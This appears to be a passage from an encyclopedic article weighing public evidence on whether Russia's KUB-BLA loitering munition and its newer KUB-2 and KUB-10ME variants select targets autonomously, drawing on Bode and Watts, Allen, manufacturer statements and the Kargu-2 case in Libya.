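A weapon can select its own targets without neural networks or a camera. Allen's example was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s. It can circle over a battlefield for hours, searching for enemy radar signals, and then attack a radar it detects. The crew decides where to send it but need not decide which radar it hits. Analysts widely consider the Harpy an autonomous weapon, though Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any army has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

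A radar is unusually easy to recognise because it broadcasts a signal, which a parked truck does not. A drone that hunted trucks by their heat alone would make terrible mistakes, but it would still be choosing its own targets. Allen himself made this general point, writing that lethal autonomy does not require advanced AI, only "a willingness to delegate decisions and freedom to military machines".

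So the KUB-BLA could still have been a cruder autonomous weapon even if Allen is right about AIVI and the shortage of training pictures. The best evidence against this is that its makers described a drone that flies to coordinates and is not designed to hit moving targets, and that Rostec mentioned neither a heat seeker nor a radar seeker in the 2019 release.

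## What the evidence can show, and what later models changed

A year after Allen's article, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two academics who study autonomy in weapons, reviewed the public evidence on the KUB-BLA. Their 2023 report covers 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 countries have acquired. It draws on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and pictures on social media. They found references to AI for only two of the 24, the Turkish Kargu-2 and ZALA's Lancet-3.

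Watts and Bode left out the KUB-BLA even though they knew that people often describe it as carrying AIVI. Their accompanying *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) traces that description, as Allen had, to ZALA's 2019 advertisement for AIVI, and concludes that it is unclear whether ZALA ever installed the software in the drone. They also warned that they had not observed any of the 24 weapons in tests or in use, and that a weapon may have automated features that no army has switched on.

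Their two publications differ slightly on human control. Both describe two modes for the KUB-BLA, in which an operator either enters coordinates or loads a picture of a type of target, such as an Abrams tank, for the drone to search for. In the April 2023 catalogue, they wrote that both modes point to a human in the loop, but in the May report they wrote that it is unclear whether a person checks a match before the drone attacks. The May wording is safer, because the public descriptions of the drone don't cover this step, which determines whether the drone is an autonomous weapon.

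The picture-matching mode may not exist. One source cited for it is the Popular Mechanics article in which Kyle Mizokami probably misread a translated press release.

The catalogue entry also contains evidence that the KUB-BLA may use a simpler arrangement, in which another drone or a soldier does most of the searching. ZALA's Alexander Zakharov said that it can receive targets from the Russian army's tactical command system and from a separate reconnaissance network. Russian state media reported that the army flies reconnaissance drones, such as the Orlan-10, in tandem with it.

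### What video of a strike shows

In May 2022, Russia's defence ministry released footage of a KUB-BLA striking an M777, an American howitzer in Ukrainian service. If a second drone filmed an attack like this from above, the footage would show a gun in a field, a small aircraft diving and an explosion. It would look the same whether someone had typed in the gun's coordinates, an operator had marked the gun on a screen, software had proposed it and an operator had agreed, or software had chosen it alone.

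Video from the attacking drone's camera would help show how it found its target. A drone flying to coordinates doesn't need to mark anything in the picture. Tracking software would probably draw a box around the gun once an operator had marked it, and recognition software might add a label such as "howitzer". But the box and label would look the same whether or not an operator then approved the attack, because the approval happens at the ground station.

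A howitzer in its firing position doesn't move, so a drone could hit it by flying to fixed coordinates. A moving target would be more informative. If a drone repeatedly hits trucks as they turn and brake, it can't be flying to fixed coordinates, so an operator or software must be following the trucks. That still wouldn't show whether the operator or the software chose them. The ministry also decides which strikes to publish, and it has little reason to release video of a drone attacking the wrong target.

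### What a wreck could reveal

A wreck can show whether the KUB-BLA has a camera, which video can't. This matters because a drone without an imaging sensor could not recognise a tank by its appearance. Watts and Bode list electro-optical cameras among its sensors. Cranny-Evans's article for EDR Magazine, *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition*, reports that analysts do not think it carries any camera, but also mentions infrared sensors that find the target at the end of the flight. Several of the drones that fell on Kyiv never exploded, so Ukrainian specialists probably know which account is right.

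If there is a camera, the next thing to examine is the processor. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range autonomous weapons, compares the computing power that different tasks need. A credit-card-sized computer like the Raspberry Pi is enough to keep a drone aimed at a target an operator has chosen. Detecting and classifying possible targets takes something more like Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module that costs more but is also on general sale.

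Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the V2U, the Russian drone that has probably attacked autonomously. The agency said the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). When specialists found a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, the agency said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, as ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports. This caution is sensible, because a missile could use the same processor just to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored images. Finding a very weak processor would be more conclusive, because it would rule out recognition on board.

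Software recovered from the drone's memory would include a trained neural network if the drone had one, and perhaps a list of the objects the network could recognise. It might also show whether the drone waits for a command before attacking. But if the drone can attack with or without approval, only a record of the flight could show which mode the crew used. Investigators may never be able to read that record, because it could be encrypted, stored at a Russian ground station or destroyed in the explosion.

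Ukraine has published detailed teardowns of other drones. Its military intelligence agency has put a 3D model of ZALA's Lancet online with a list of its electronic components, including the video and navigation modules, according to dev.ua's *GUR discovered 62 foreign components in the Lancet and Scalpel drones*. No comparable public list appears to exist for the KUB-BLA. A drone handbook by Червяков, Євтушенко and colleagues (2024), published by the institute of Ukraine's security service, covers the KUB in only about three pages, compared with ten for the Lancet.

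Careful work on one part of a drone also doesn't guarantee accuracy about the rest. Fenix Insight's *ZALA KUB-BLA*, an ordnance reference page, examines pictures of the warhead closely and compares it with particular Russian submunitions, but it asserts without similar detail that the drone uses AI to identify targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A similar dispute had already arisen over the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with a warhead, made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts suggested that forces allied with Libya's Turkish-backed government may have used it a year earlier to attack militias without immediate human supervision. STM denied this. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Guleryuz, said the drone was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets".

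STM's earlier advertising makes the denial harder to accept. Watts and Bode found that the company had apparently advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report, and that a 2018 video showed the drone using target-detection software to identify and attack a parked pick-up truck. After the report, STM dropped this language and described the Kargu-2 as having a human in the loop. Its publicity is not enough to establish whether the company was correcting an exaggeration or playing down a real capability.

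The evidence against the Kargu-2 was stronger than the evidence against the KUB-BLA. STM had claimed an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2 specifically, and UN investigators had described a specific use of it in Libya. But two years later, Bode and Watts were still uncertain how much control humans had there.

The Kargu-2 case slightly weakens Allen's argument that Kalashnikov would have advertised autonomy if the KUB-BLA had it. STM, the Kargu-2's manufacturer, changed its language after a scandal, which shows that bad publicity can make a company more discreet. But ZALA described the KUB-BLA's guidance in much the same way in 2019 and 2022, and the 2019 description came three years before anyone called the drone a killer robot.

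### The KUB-BLA in combat

The drone performed poorly in its first weeks in Ukraine. According to Ukrainian officials, the one that came down in Podil on 12 March 2022 carried about a kilogram of explosives with metal ball bearings and set the roof of a tall building on fire. Two days later, the Twitter account Ukraine Weapons Tracker, which Bode and Watts cite, wrote that the drones seemed to have "serious problems with detonation". It reported two more crashes in the following nine days. Bode and Watts thought either the drones had malfunctioned or Ukrainian electronic warfare had disabled them, but neither explanation is evidence about who chose the targets.

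Russia seems to have used the KUB-BLA rarely at first, but TASS reported in June 2022 that it was in wide use. In December 2023, Kalashnikov said production had doubled in recent months. Cranny-Evans reports that by then special forces and airborne troops seemed to be the main users of Russia's loitering munitions, and that they probably flew the KUB-BLA mostly with reconnaissance drones.

Videos of its attacks suggested another weakness, that the drone sometimes had to explode very close to a target to damage it. Footage from Kalashnikov suggests a blast radius of only about 3 metres. On 25 December 2023, Kalashnikov's president, Alan Lushnikov, announced a version with a more powerful warhead and said that the first batch was on its way to the customer. A more powerful warhead helps a drone that flies to satellite coordinates, because they can easily be a few metres off.

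The limit to stationary targets is more relevant to the dispute. Watts and Bode report it too, and Cranny-Evans adds that the drone seems unable to change its path once it begins its approach. These limits don't rule out target recognition, because software could identify a parked truck, work out its position and send the drone there. But it would be odd for ZALA to solve the harder problem of recognition and leave out tracking.

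### The KUB-2 and the KUB-10ME

The newer drones in the family come from Kalashnikov, which presents them under its own name, not ZALA's. It developed at least one of them, the KUB-2-2E, with Izhevsk Unmanned Systems, according to *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export* (Khomenko, 2026). The newer drones' software may therefore be unrelated to AIVI.

| Model | First shown | Range | Warhead | Guidance, as Russian companies describe it |
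|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUB-BLA | 2019 | 7 or 40 km, depending on the source | 3 kg | Coordinates, entered manually or taken from an image |
| KUB-2E | 2025 | over 40 km | up to 4.6 kg | Preset satellite coordinates, with an optional camera |
| KUB-10ME | 2026 | over 100 km | 10 or 11 kg | Homing seeker with "elements" of AI |

Kalashnikov showed the KUB-2E in Abu Dhabi in February 2025 and said that Russian forces were already using it. Kalra (2025) reported for Janes in *IDEX 2025* that the KUB-2E needs a crew of three and strikes preset coordinates. The Skat-350M reconnaissance drone can send it a target's coordinates. If the 2019 drone had been able to recognise targets, Kalashnikov would probably have offered more than strikes on preset coordinates six years later.

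By November 2026, Rostec was claiming more for the KUB-2, the version for Russian forces. The drone's optical system lets an operator lock on to a target automatically and follow it, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский «Куб» обеспечил экономическое истощение противника* (2026). Rostec gave mortar crews and small boats as examples of targets, and said the drone can fly the last stretch without a constant link to its operator. Locking on to a target and following it is target tracking, which Allen thought the 2019 model already had.

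A few days earlier, Lenta.ru's *Российский «КУБ-2-2Э» ударит роем* (2026) had described the KUB-2's system as able to lock on and strike in manual or automatic modes. "Automatic" could mean that the software finds a target by itself, or only that it keeps tracking one after an operator has selected it. The November statement mentions an operator, which favours the second meaning.

The KUB-10ME is the first model in the family for which Kalashnikov's head has clearly claimed AI in the guidance. In August 2026, Lushnikov said that it had a homing seeker "with elements of AI", as quoted in Говорит Москва's *В зоне СВО появится новый боеприпас «Куб-10МЭ» с искусственным интеллектом*. A homing seeker is the sensor and software that steer a weapon on to its target. The "elements" could be a neural network that recognises tanks, or one that helps the drone keep tracking a marked tank when smoke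 partly hides it. In *Russia's New Tactical KUB-10ME Drone Raises Questions*, Kohanets also found contradictions and undisclosed figures in Kalashnikov's announcement.

The strongest claim about the newer drones comes from *Умный охотник* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. It reports that early KUBs worked strictly from set coordinates, but that upgraded ones have a "free hunter" mode, in which a drone searches a given area and immediately destroys a target it detects. Taken literally, this describes an autonomous weapon. The article also contains the clearest statement in the Russian press that the original KUB-BLA was not one.

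Both halves of the claim are weakly supported, because the newspaper does not attribute the claim to Kalashnikov. The article is also imprecise about other details. It says the upgraded drones have quiet electric motors, but as Rozouvan noted, images of the KUB-10ME appear to show a piston engine. It also says the operator receives the seeker's picture almost until impact, which would allow a person to approve the attack.

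Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, told the radio station Говорит Москва that Russian operators always confirm the targets that AI finds (*Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы*, 2026). By his account, the KUB-10ME has target recognition but is semi-autonomous. However, Knutov does not speak for the manufacturer, and his claim about Russian practice in general is hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian intelligence found in the V2U.

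To confirm a target, the operator also needs a working radio link to the drone, which may be more than 100 km away. The Skat-350M can relay the signal, but Rozouvan found it unclear whether the KUB-10ME needs that relay to attack at full range. Kalashnikov has not explained what the drone does if the link fails before an operator has approved a target. It could turn away, crash or attack anyway, and it would be autonomous only if it attacked.

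Lushnikov said in August that the KUB-10ME had already gone to the army and would soon appear at the front. In October, a Kalashnikov manager said the company had tested it in mountain conditions. No report of its combat use seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Allen's forecasts

In the CSIS article where he doubted the killer-robot story, Allen also predicted how Russian drones would develop if the war dragged on. He expected both sides to use more jammers and Russia to want drones that depend less on a remote pilot. He also expected Western equipment in Ukraine to give Russia its best opportunity yet to collect training pictures.

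The forecast about jamming has held up well. Rostec now advertises that the KUB-2 resists electronic warfare and can finish an attack without a constant link. Molfar Intelligence Institute reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to targets and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. The institute argues that Russia has another reason to want full autonomy. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can only attack places whose coordinates its crew already knows. To hit moving vehicles deep in Ukraine, it would have to find them by itself.

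But an army can also respond to jamming by improving its radio links. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Russia has fitted KUB and other drones with mesh modems, which pass a signal from one drone to the next. The Skat-350M relay serves the same purpose. These links help keep an operator involved. A KUB-2 that completes its dive alone after an operator has chosen the target is still semi-autonomous.

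There is less evidence for the forecast about training pictures. According to Allen's Russian military source, the planned catalogue of NATO equipment would let drones identify a vehicle visible for only a few seconds or partly behind cover. Molfar has since found Russian patents for automatic recognition of military equipment, with a researcher from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology among the authors. These patents are evidence that Russians are working on the problem, but not that a KUB carries the software or that anyone trained it on pictures from Ukraine.

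Allen also thought sanctions would hold Russia back by leaving it short of the chips that advanced AI needs. The Nvidia modules in the V2U and the cruise missile show that at least some of those chips still reach Russian weapons makers.
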